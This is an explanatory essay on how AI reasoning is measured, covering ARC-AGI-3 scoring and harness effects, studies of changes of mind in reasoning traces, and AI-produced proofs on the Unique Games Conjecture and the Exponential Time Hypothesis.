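ARC Prize had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified only if at least two finished every level the first time they saw it. As with ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's 100% human score therefore describes people collectively, not a typical person.

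### Scoring by the number of actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. For each level it completes, the score is

(human baseline ÷ the model's actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. A model that matches it gets 100%, and one that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. A model that takes fewer can get up to 115%, which partly offsets extra actions on other levels of the same game. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think or run calculations between moves for any length of time without lowering its score.

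Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels score zero. Here is an invented game, cut down to three levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | (10 ÷ 20)² = 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | (20 ÷ 25)² = 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | Not finished | 0% |

The score for the game is the weighted average:

(1 × 25% + 2 × 64% + 3 × 0%) ÷ 6 = 25.5%

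A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. The overall score is the average across all games.

The model in this example scored only about a quarter despite finishing two of the three levels, so a model with a low score may have made a fair amount of progress. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level. This barely lowers a slow model's score, because finishing at that point would earn only (1 ÷ 5)², or 4%, of the credit for the level.

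A score of 100% is also hard for people to reach, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester's score on the public games at about 48%.

### What 160 replays showed

In spring 2026 the foundation examined 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 playing the public games. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the researchers wrote down a winning strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 didn't normally return its reasoning, so they ran it in a mode that asked it to describe its thinking more explicitly.

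Models most often failed by identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus had found by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never combined these actions into a plan, and it scored zero.

Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew. Their reasoning mentioned Tetris, Breakout (a bat and ball that knock out bricks), Sokoban (pushing crates onto marked squares), Pong, Frogger and several others. A slight visual resemblance could lead a model to assume that the whole game worked like a familiar one, and it then used its actions to test moves from that game. In ls20, for example, the player carries a symbol around a map and has to change its shape and colour to match a target. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for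 Breakout and scored zero.

Familiar games can sometimes be a useful guide. One of the public games, ka59, requires pushing, and pushing things into place is the central move in Sokoban. ARC Prize accepts that recalling general ideas can help, but it thinks the models went wrong by taking the comparison literally and basing their moves on it.

Some models won a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. GPT-5.5 had identified a second character that the player could switch to, and switching might look like teleporting. The mistake did not matter on the first level, but the second required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus instead developed its theory into a firmer one, that clicking each target would fill it, and never recovered.

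The same problem appeared in the ConceptARC study, where a model could produce the right grid using an unintended rule, such as sorting colour numbers. In ka59 the next level exposed the mistake, but someone who saw only that Opus had passed level one would have had no reason to suspect it.

The two models also failed in different ways that their scores don't reveal. Opus tended to settle on a theory early and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 had more ideas, including some right ones, but didn't stick with them. In ar25, where pieces move together with their mirror images, it identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

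### How far this resembles a mental set

Opus's trouble in ka59 looks much like the mental set Luchins produced in his water-jar experiments. But Luchins had people practise a correct method several times, whereas Opus's theory was wrong from the start and had happened to work once.

Mistaking ls20 for Breakout is more like what happens with the nine-dot problem, which reminds people of a dot-to-dot picture. In both cases the solver follows a method because of how the problem looks, without having used it successfully on that problem before.

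It is less certain that knowledge of old games caused the failures. Luchins compared trained people with untrained ones, and Malek and colleagues gave models the same logic in an unfamiliar setting, but ARC Prize's analysis has no such comparison. A model may mention Tetris only because it has already failed to work out how the game works. Researchers could test this by redrawing ls20 to remove any resemblance to Breakout while keeping the same rules. If models then played better, the resemblance had been misleading them.

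The comparison with an impasse is weaker, because neither model had run out of things to try. Opus had a plan that it treated as correct, and GPT-5.5 produced more theories than it could use.

Participants in the nine-dot experiments could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, which GPT-5.5 may not have been able to do. OpenAI later found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's next model after every move. If the harness did the same to GPT-5.5, the lost reasoning may partly explain why the model kept reconsidering which game it was playing.

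### Two settings and a threefold rise

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The company found this odd, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved long-standing problems in mathematics. When its researchers watched the model play, they noticed two features of the harness that made learning difficult:

- After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and the short notes it had written beside them, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh every turn.
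- When the record of the game grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 grids.

OpenAI instead kept the reasoning from turn to turn and, rather than dropping old material, used compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. With both changes, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first.

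OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than the official score. But the experiment was simple, with the same model and the same games, and ARC Prize later found an even larger effect with OpenAI's next model, Astra. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in the "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's own memory features.

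The table gives official scores from ARC Prize, with some of the later ones as reported by Faisal.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
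| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% comes from a running list that doesn't specify the harness, but Fable 5.2's standard score is much lower, so the model presumably used the adapter to reach 97.7%. The same list includes a score of 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon, also from November.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9%, which news reports compared with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months and can't be explained by the change of harness.

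Not every recent model does well on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. Skill with the grid puzzles evidently isn't enough for the games, at least in the harness this model used.

### What memory supplies

If a harness that preserves memory gives the models something like a hint, the higher scores would overstate their ability, but if it removes a handicap that the human testers never had, the lower scores would understate their ability.

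The handicap explanation is more convincing for retained reasoning. Unlike a hint about the nine dots, which gives information about the solution, keeping a model's earlier thoughts gives it only what it had already worked out about the game, and the setting is the same for every game. People in the human tests could all remember their reasoning between moves. A fairer human comparison for the old harness would be a relay in which a different person makes each move after reading the record and a short note from the previous player. Doing badly in such a relay wouldn't show that people couldn't work out rules.

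ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard harness as well. It believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and using one harness for every company's models makes comparison easier. Deciding what to write down is also a useful skill, but it is a different skill from discovering a rule, so a low score with the standard harness could reflect a weakness in either.

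Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort show how much the harness matters. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the provider adapter, about 34 points more than its best result in the standard harness. Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve at this setting, so most of the gain there probably came from keeping the conversation together. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). Perhaps when it couldn't reason privately, it did more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

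Other harnesses provide more than ordinary memory. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-5.6 Sol in the official harness and added one feature at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| What the researchers changed | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Nothing: official harness, with grids as text | 13.3% |
| Pictures instead of text | 47.3% |
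| More time and more actions | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation with compaction | 65.8% |
| Two files for notes, with advice to build a revisable model of the game | 70.1% |
| A store of every past frame, which the model can search and enlarge | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values for any part of the picture | 99.0% |

How much each step adds depends on the order of the steps. Pictures added 34 points at the start, but when Han and colleagues put text grids back into the finished harness, the model did about as well as with pictures. Pictures may have helped at the start partly because each takes up about 300 tokens, compared with roughly 4,000 for a text grid, so more of the game could fit into a limited memory.

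Some of these features do more than remove a handicap. The people ARC Prize tested had no recording of every frame, no exact colour readings and no notepad. The advice to build a revisable model of the game also hints mildly at a method, but not at any particular rule. The 99.0% score therefore comes from a model with aids that people lacked, while the 65.8% score comes from conditions closer to theirs.

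A harness can also contain knowledge of particular games. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize took this as evidence that harnesses built around known games don't carry over reliably to new ones. The 97.1% score also showed that the model could read the grids and send its moves, so its zeros had some other cause.

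Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness that deals directly with the failures in the replays. The model has to write its theory of the game as a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness then works as follows:

1. It runs the program on every move so far and reports any prediction that was wrong.
2. It lets the model search for a plan inside the program, without using up actions in the game.
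3. It carries out the plan one action at a time, and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

With this harness, four model set-ups scored between 86.1% and 99.2% on the public games, up from between 1.2% and 20.2%. On the ten hardest games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full harness and 52.4% when the harness no longer stopped at a wrong prediction. In one level of ls20, the model without that check assumed it could refuel repeatedly at stations that work only once. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign that something was wrong, then ran out of energy.

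The model still has to find each game's rules itself, but Schema imposes a habit of testing that the models in the replays lacked. A person who succeeded only when an experimenter pointed out each failed prediction would deserve credit for finding the rules, but somewhat less for noticing when a rule was wrong.

### Astra's notes and its economy of moves

In the standard harness, Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand that it made up for each game. In s5i5, a game with mechanisms that grow and shrink, one plan read `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. The plan lists the changes in order, and 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms. Another note recorded where to click for each operation. In a different game, Astra wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, where `P` is the player's position and `empty` means the player was carrying nothing.

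ARC Prize has seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. The notes are good evidence that Astra kept track of the game it was playing, since those positions and lengths could not have come from any other game. They are weaker evidence about where its understanding of the rules came from, because someone who had played a hundred games with growing and shrinking mechanisms could write the same notes.

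Astra also used familiar categories. In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards by writing programs called `maze_solver.py`, `combat_solver.py` and `patrol_solver.py`. Mazes and patrols, like Tetris blocks, are standard parts of video games. But Astra also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Both Astra and the earlier models seem to have used knowledge of other games, and part of the difference between them may be that Astra checked whether that knowledge applied.

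In the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

This may not mean that Astra learns twice as fast as people. The testers received $5 for each game they finished, regardless of how many moves they took, and an extra move takes a person almost no effort. Astra could also do any amount of planning between moves without adding to its move count.

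We would also expect a low action count from a solver that already knew the type of game. In Nasvytis and Fan's matchstick experiment, people considered fewer moves once they were reusing a method. ARC Prize estimates an "optimal playthrough" for its games, the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the rules, and these estimates could help show whether Astra recognised the rules or discovered them. A solver who has to discover the rules should usually need more actions, because it takes some moves to find out what the controls do. If Astra came close to the optimum on levels that introduce a new rule, that would suggest it had recognised the rule. If it used extra actions on those levels and few afterwards, it more likely discovered the rule. However, ARC Prize's report compares Astra only with the human median.

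### Discovery or practice on similar games?

Memorised solutions probably do not explain the rise. Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 contest, scored 72.56% on the fully private games with a system that can run offline, so a system can do well on games it had no chance of seeing. An earlier version, which won a prize in the summer, used a small open model that wrote and ran its own code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that tools they had built by hand made it play worse, so the designers' own knowledge of the games probably contributed little.

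Practice on similar games is harder to exclude. When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that developers could train a model on large numbers of computer-generated imitations, and said it would try to discount scores gained that way. To do so, it would need to know what a company had trained its model on. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't say whether OpenAI trained the model on the public games or anything like them, and it describes no sign of such training comparable to Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of ARC's colour code.

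The timing of the improvement in scores is weak evidence that models have trained on such games. According to Zeng and colleagues, models whose training data ended before the launch of ARC-AGI-3 have scored at most 30% on the public games in the official harness. Later models have done much better, which training on such games would explain. But later models are also better at mathematics, programming and most other things, so general improvement would explain the higher scores equally well.

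In the harness experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 99.0% on the same games without any further training, so extra practice can't explain the gain. The model already had what it needed to find the rules, which might have been a general ability to reason or knowledge gained from similar games. Either way, its original score was a poor measure of what it could do, much as people who had read the fortress story seemed unable to solve the radiation problem until someone gave them a hint.

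A test that looks quite different from ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence of discovery. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, consists of games made of short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, and the player must work out both the hidden rules and how to win. In one game, the player tests strings to see which ones a secret rule accepts, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. Zeng and colleagues report that Astra, at maximum effort in a basic harness, won 19 of the 21 public games, and all 21 with Schema. Practice with coloured grids would be little help in reading such strings. The games also appeared only weeks before Astra's release, which left little time to train on them.

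General practice at finding hidden rules may well have helped Astra with both tests. If so, it had learned something that works on more than one kind of problem, which is close to what people mean by reasoning ability. The scores would be weaker evidence of reasoning if they came from practice that helps only with ARC-style games, but the DiG-bench result makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation.

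### What ARC Prize does not claim

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and “meaningful progress towards generalization”. It also says the result doesn't show that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached general intelligence.

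Its main reason is that the games are narrow. They have a fixed format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal. Much of what people learn to do has none of these features.

Astra's near-perfect scores don't extend to every unfamiliar game. MazeBench is a three-dimensional maze of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect. When Zeng and colleagues ran Astra with OpenAI's coding software, it found 23 gems in 20,673 actions. With Schema, it found 33 in 27,819 actions. The 50 best human players found a median of 29 gems, but they took about 66,000 actions on average. Astra was therefore competitive with very persistent people, but even its better run left two thirds of the gems uncollected.

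## Changes of mind in reasoning traces: do models restructure a problem?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace sometimes contains a phrase such as "wait, let me reconsider". If such phrases mark the point where a model switches from one way of representing a problem to another, traces can provide evidence of restructuring, which test scores can't.

### Where the "aha moment" came from

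The idea spread with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes telling the model to write its reasoning before its answer, then rewarding correct answers without teaching it how to reason. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common. While solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an early version of the model wrote “Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here” and started again.

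The DeepSeek researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its approach. But in the excerpt they published, the model starts over by squaring both sides of the equation, just as it did the first time, so the excerpt doesn't show it seeing the problem in a new way.

The phrases and the behaviour can also occur separately. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions that in one attempt to reproduce the result, models already reflected on their work at the start of training, before rewards could have taught them to. In another, a model learned to correct itself without using such human-sounding language.

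### Counting changes of course

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of mind in more than a million traces. They trained three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them every 50 training steps. The tasks were cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way.

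The researchers counted a shift only if the trace contained a cue such as "wait" and the model then materially changed its plan, for example by switching methods or rejecting its first answer. GPT-4o judged whether the plan had changed, and its labels agreed well with human judges'. By this definition, 6.31% of traces contained a shift.

For the smallest model, 2.57% of traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.44% of traces without one. That comparison is misleading because it mixes the three tasks. About 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing whether it changed course or not. The separate results are more informative:

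| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |

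In mathematics, traces with shifts were clearly more likely to end in wrong answers, partly because models change course more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the smallest model's accuracy gap between traces with and without shifts shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. The crossword result is unclear, since traces with shifts did 6 points worse in another analysis in the paper. The paper also gives incompatible shift rates for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to the model that made the "aha moment" famous.

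A model may change its approach because the attempt is already going badly, so even the 8-point gap doesn't show that the change does harm. In the same way, drivers who take a detour are more likely to arrive late because they have usually run into traffic.

### Do shifts help when the model is uncertain?

A change of mind might be more useful when the model has reason to doubt its answer. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, which for each token the model writes is

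−Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. The researchers averaged it over each response and compared the most uncertain fifth with the rest.

In mathematics, traces with a shift did 22.9 points worse than other traces when the model was fairly certain, but only 7.4 points worse when it was uncertain. After adjustment for the problem, the smaller gap could easily have been due to chance. There was no sign that shifts reliably helped, even when the model was uncertain.

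Prompting the models to reconsider worked better. The researchers ran each problem again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". The smallest model's mathematics score rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the gain was larger when the model had been uncertain. On crosswords and Rush Hour, the score rose by less than half a point.

These models had little opportunity to benefit from reconsidering. Their mathematics answers were limited to 750 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's could run to thousands. The crossword prompt also told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so some of the crossword shifts may have resulted from that instruction.

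*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examines longer traces, including 6,000 from Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. It distinguishes single repairs, after which the model moves on, from bursts of repeated revision. Traces that ended in wrong answers contained more revisions and more late bursts, and the same pattern appeared in 11 other combinations of models and problems. How often and how late a model changes its mind may be more informative than whether it does.

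### A new phrase or a new interpretation

Rebus puzzles, which represent words through pictures and the arrangement of letters, are closer to the insight problems that psychologists use. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 rebuses and examined how each model's interpretation changed.

They first marked every possible "Aha", such as a reflective phrase, a failed check or a new answer. They then called it substantive only if it met four conditions:

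1. The model already had an interpretation.
2. Something identifiable triggered the change.
3. The model changed its answer, its use of the clues or its account of how they fit together.
4. The change rested on evidence in the puzzle.

In one puzzle, the letters M and A sit inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first considered "man-in-the-moon", then wrote "No, let us sound it out carefully" and read the picture as M + A + in + E, or Maine. It then wrote "Let us reconsider" but repeated the same answer for the same reason, so only the first revision counts as a substantive change of mind.

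Across the models, 6,386 of 19,165 possible "Aha" moments, or a third, were substantive. The share ranged from 14.7% for Kimi K2.6 to 67.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't rank the models by insight, because several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, ran with extended reasoning switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol's traces averaged 105 characters, compared with more than 19,000 for Kimi K3.

The researchers scored each interpretation on its answer, its coverage of the clues and its consistency, so a "better" interpretation could still have the wrong answer. Added up over the eleven models, the substantive changes turned out as follows:

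| Outcome | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model found a better interpretation and kept it | 2,413 | 38% |
| The model found a better interpretation but dropped it | 1,435 | 22% |
| The model found nothing better and dropped the new idea | 1,073 | 17% |
| The model kept a new interpretation that was no better | 1,119 | 18% |
| The model kept a new interpretation that was worse | 346 | 5% |

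Doubao 2.1 Pro accounts for nearly half of the better interpretations that models dropped. In traces where a model explicitly noticed a conflict, it made no effective revision afterwards 33% to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

Still, changes of answer helped more often than they hurt, though the models seldom recovered from a wrong start. In the traces where the researchers could identify both a first and a final answer, the models corrected 115 of 1,560 wrong first answers and changed 33 of 744 right ones to wrong ones. Comparing first and final answers is a fairer test than comparing traces with and without shifts, because each puzzle serves as its own control.

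Language models did much of the labelling, so the exact counts are uncertain. In a check against 62 effective revisions that people had confirmed, the full criteria flagged 60 events, 11 of them wrongly. Reflective phrases such as "wait" were a less reliable sign of insight. Used alone, they flagged 85 events, 37 of them wrongly.

### Getting stuck on a first idea

Guo, Qin and colleagues then tested whether a model's earlier reasoning keeps it from abandoning a wrong answer. They stopped two Qwen models just after each had reached an answer and flagged a conflict with the evidence. The model then continued either with all its earlier reasoning or with only the picture, the task and a standard note of the evidence and the conflict. They did the same with some correct answers.

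| Model | What it saw | Kept a wrong answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Spoiled a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Earlier reasoning | 34 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 1 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Note only | 15 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 4 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Earlier reasoning | 21 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Note only | 4 of 44 | 7 of 44 | 9 of 31 |

Without their earlier reasoning, both models gave up wrong answers far more often, so their first ideas had apparently been acting much like a mental set. But they usually replaced one wrong answer with another, much as people can draw outside the nine dots and still fail to solve the puzzle. The small rise in corrections could be due to chance.

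Removing the reasoning also seems to have changed some right answers, so it isn't a general remedy. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when the software preserved its reasoning. The results may differ because a rebus picture contains all the clues, so a model can easily start again, whereas a player who forgets what it learned about a game has to learn it again.

In a separate experiment, Guo, Qin and colleagues gave three models a written description of each picture, and the models' scores rose by 10 to 16 points. Adding a hint about the type of solution changed the scores by a further +5, +1 and −2 points. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in reading the picture, at least for these models.

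### When the picture suggests the wrong meaning

In the Remote Associates Test, a standard test of creative thinking, the solver sees three words, such as sandwich, golf and house, and must find a fourth that links them (club). In *CREATE*, Yang, Jangra and Muresan (2026) replaced the words with photographs that show the wrong sense of each word. For example, the answer to photographs of a grasshopper, a motorcycle sidecar and a screwdriver is "cocktail". The solver must name what is in each picture and then set aside the meaning it shows.

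Twenty-five people tried 16 puzzles each and solved 22.8% on average within three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.5%, while none of the other ten models got above 12.5%. When the models received the words instead of the pictures, every model's score rose by at least 30 percentage points, and Opus reached 90%.

So the models had learned most of the links they failed to find. But the written version is an easier task. The word "screwdriver" can immediately suggest a cocktail, while a photograph of the tool makes the cocktail harder to think of. A language model wrote the word puzzles and may have favoured links that such models find easily. The researchers also didn't test people on the written version.

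In 146 runs, a model told to work step by step named all three words correctly from the pictures, but it found the link in only 26% of those runs. When models received the same words as text, they found the link 53% of the time. Failure to recognise the objects can't explain that gap. The pictures may have kept the models from considering the words' other meanings, although the instructions in the two prompts also differed.

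The wrong answers support this explanation. Of the models' wrong answers, 22.8% described what the photographs literally showed, compared with 8.9% of people's. For example, one wrong answer for photographs of a spiral shell, a bent elbow and a wagon wheel was "spiral", but the correct link was types of pasta.

People gave up on 37.5% of the puzzles, about half the time without making a guess, while the models always gave an answer. People seem to have recognised more often that they had no satisfactory answer, which is one way of noticing an impasse. However, the basic prompt only asked the models for the shared concept. To test whether the models could recognise a bad answer, researchers would need to let them give up and reward them for using that option well.

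### Does a trace show how the model reached its answer?

All the trace studies depend on what a model writes, and people's accounts of their own solutions can leave out what helped them. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether each written step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects.

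More than 30% of the steps Kimi K2.6 wrote on a set of mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering them made almost no difference. In some of these steps, a model appeared to check its work. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model gave a wrong answer without using the check. The method suits calculations better than changes of interpretation, which may involve no numbers.

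Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, instead trained a program to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a trace. On easy questions, the program could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the text revealed it. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the program had predicted the model's answer with over 90% confidence from the start. On harder science questions, the written reasoning and the internal signs of an answer developed together.

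At least some changes of mind were genuine. They were about twice as common per step in traces where the program was less certain of the answer (4.5% of steps against 2.0%). But their timing didn't reliably match the internal changes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) suggests that one reason is that models use "wait" in two ways. The word tends to introduce a new line of thought before the right answer becomes likely, and a check afterwards.

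A model can also change its mind without writing anything, and a search for phrases such as "wait" would miss the change. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons through internal steps rather than words. On multiple-choice questions, it settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases, and it was more accurate when it did so. In 72% of the switches, the answer it abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The model seems to have started with a superficial match and then rejected it, which is closer to restructuring than many of the moments marked "wait".

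## Unsolved mathematics and very easy questions: evidence from outside puzzle tests

A model can recall an answer only if someone has written it down. Nobody has published the answer to an unsolved mathematics problem, so such problems test for recall more strictly than puzzles that their designers hoped were new.

Unsolved mathematics problems also avoid a weakness of grid puzzles, which a model can answer correctly by using an unintended rule. A correct proof has to be right at every step, and a program called Lean can check the steps. However, the formal statement that Lean checks may differ from what mathematicians meant by the problem.

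On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. A refutation of a central hypothesis in computer science followed later that month. Experts have begun to separate the new ideas in this work from the known techniques.

### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It can be explained with a room full of clocks and a list of requirements such as "clock B must be three hours ahead of clock A". If all the requirements can be met at once, meeting them is easy, because setting one clock determines every clock linked to it. The conjecture says that when some requirements must be broken, and the clocks have enough hours on them, it is NP-hard to tell a list where 99% of the requirements can be met at once from one where at most 1% can. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving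 NP-hard problems.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing down a value with enough redundancy that a checker can catch mistakes by reading only a few places. Researchers already had a "long code" and a "short code" for this kind of proof, and Moshkovitz said the new one was neither.

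In *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of 38 of the 372 problems, Xie (2026) also rates the central device as new, meaning that a search found no precedent for it even though its parts are classical. The device is built so that an existing result, the KMS inverse theorem, then applies to it unchanged.

Both judgements are early. Moshkovitz wrote on the night of the release, when almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. She also complained that the citations were often irrelevant, which makes it harder to trace where the ideas came from. Xie's ratings rely on an AI system that read each proof and searched the literature, and that system may have missed a precedent.

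Specialists already knew the strategy of looking for a better code. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture at MIT, heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. Three days later, he and two graduate students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker related conjecture, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, and they too had constructed a new code, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). OpenAI's model probably didn't get its idea from their paper, because the rumours came first. It seems to have used a known strategy to build a code that no specialist had built.

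### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second case concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver has *n* on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for three of the switches, for example 1 on, 2 off and 3 on, and at least one of the three must be in the position named. The solver must determine whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

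Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for *n* switches and *m* rules as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n ÷ √log n).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so for any fixed *c* it eventually falls below *cn*, and the hypothesis is false.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the main idea with three switches and two rules: "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". The algorithm counts the settings that obey both rules, and here there are five. Because the rules share switch 2, one can't simply count for each rule separately and multiply. The algorithm gets round this as follows:

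1. In the second rule, it replaces switch 2 with a blend, (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3, where T works like a dial. The formula that counts good settings now gives 5 − 2T.
2. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which makes 3 × 1 = 3.
3. The formula is a straight line with a slope of −2. Following it back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the number of good settings in the original puzzle.

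Many of the proof's supporting techniques are old. Mathematicians have long reconstructed curves from a few points, and they already knew how to turn an arbitrary puzzle into one with few rules per switch. Dias and Lima identify the main technical step as a construction that lets large, tangled puzzles split at a few dial positions while keeping the total work below 2ⁿ. That construction and the use of the dial are most likely the new parts. Replacing one puzzle with a family of related ones resembles restructuring, but a finished proof doesn't show how the model arrived at the idea.

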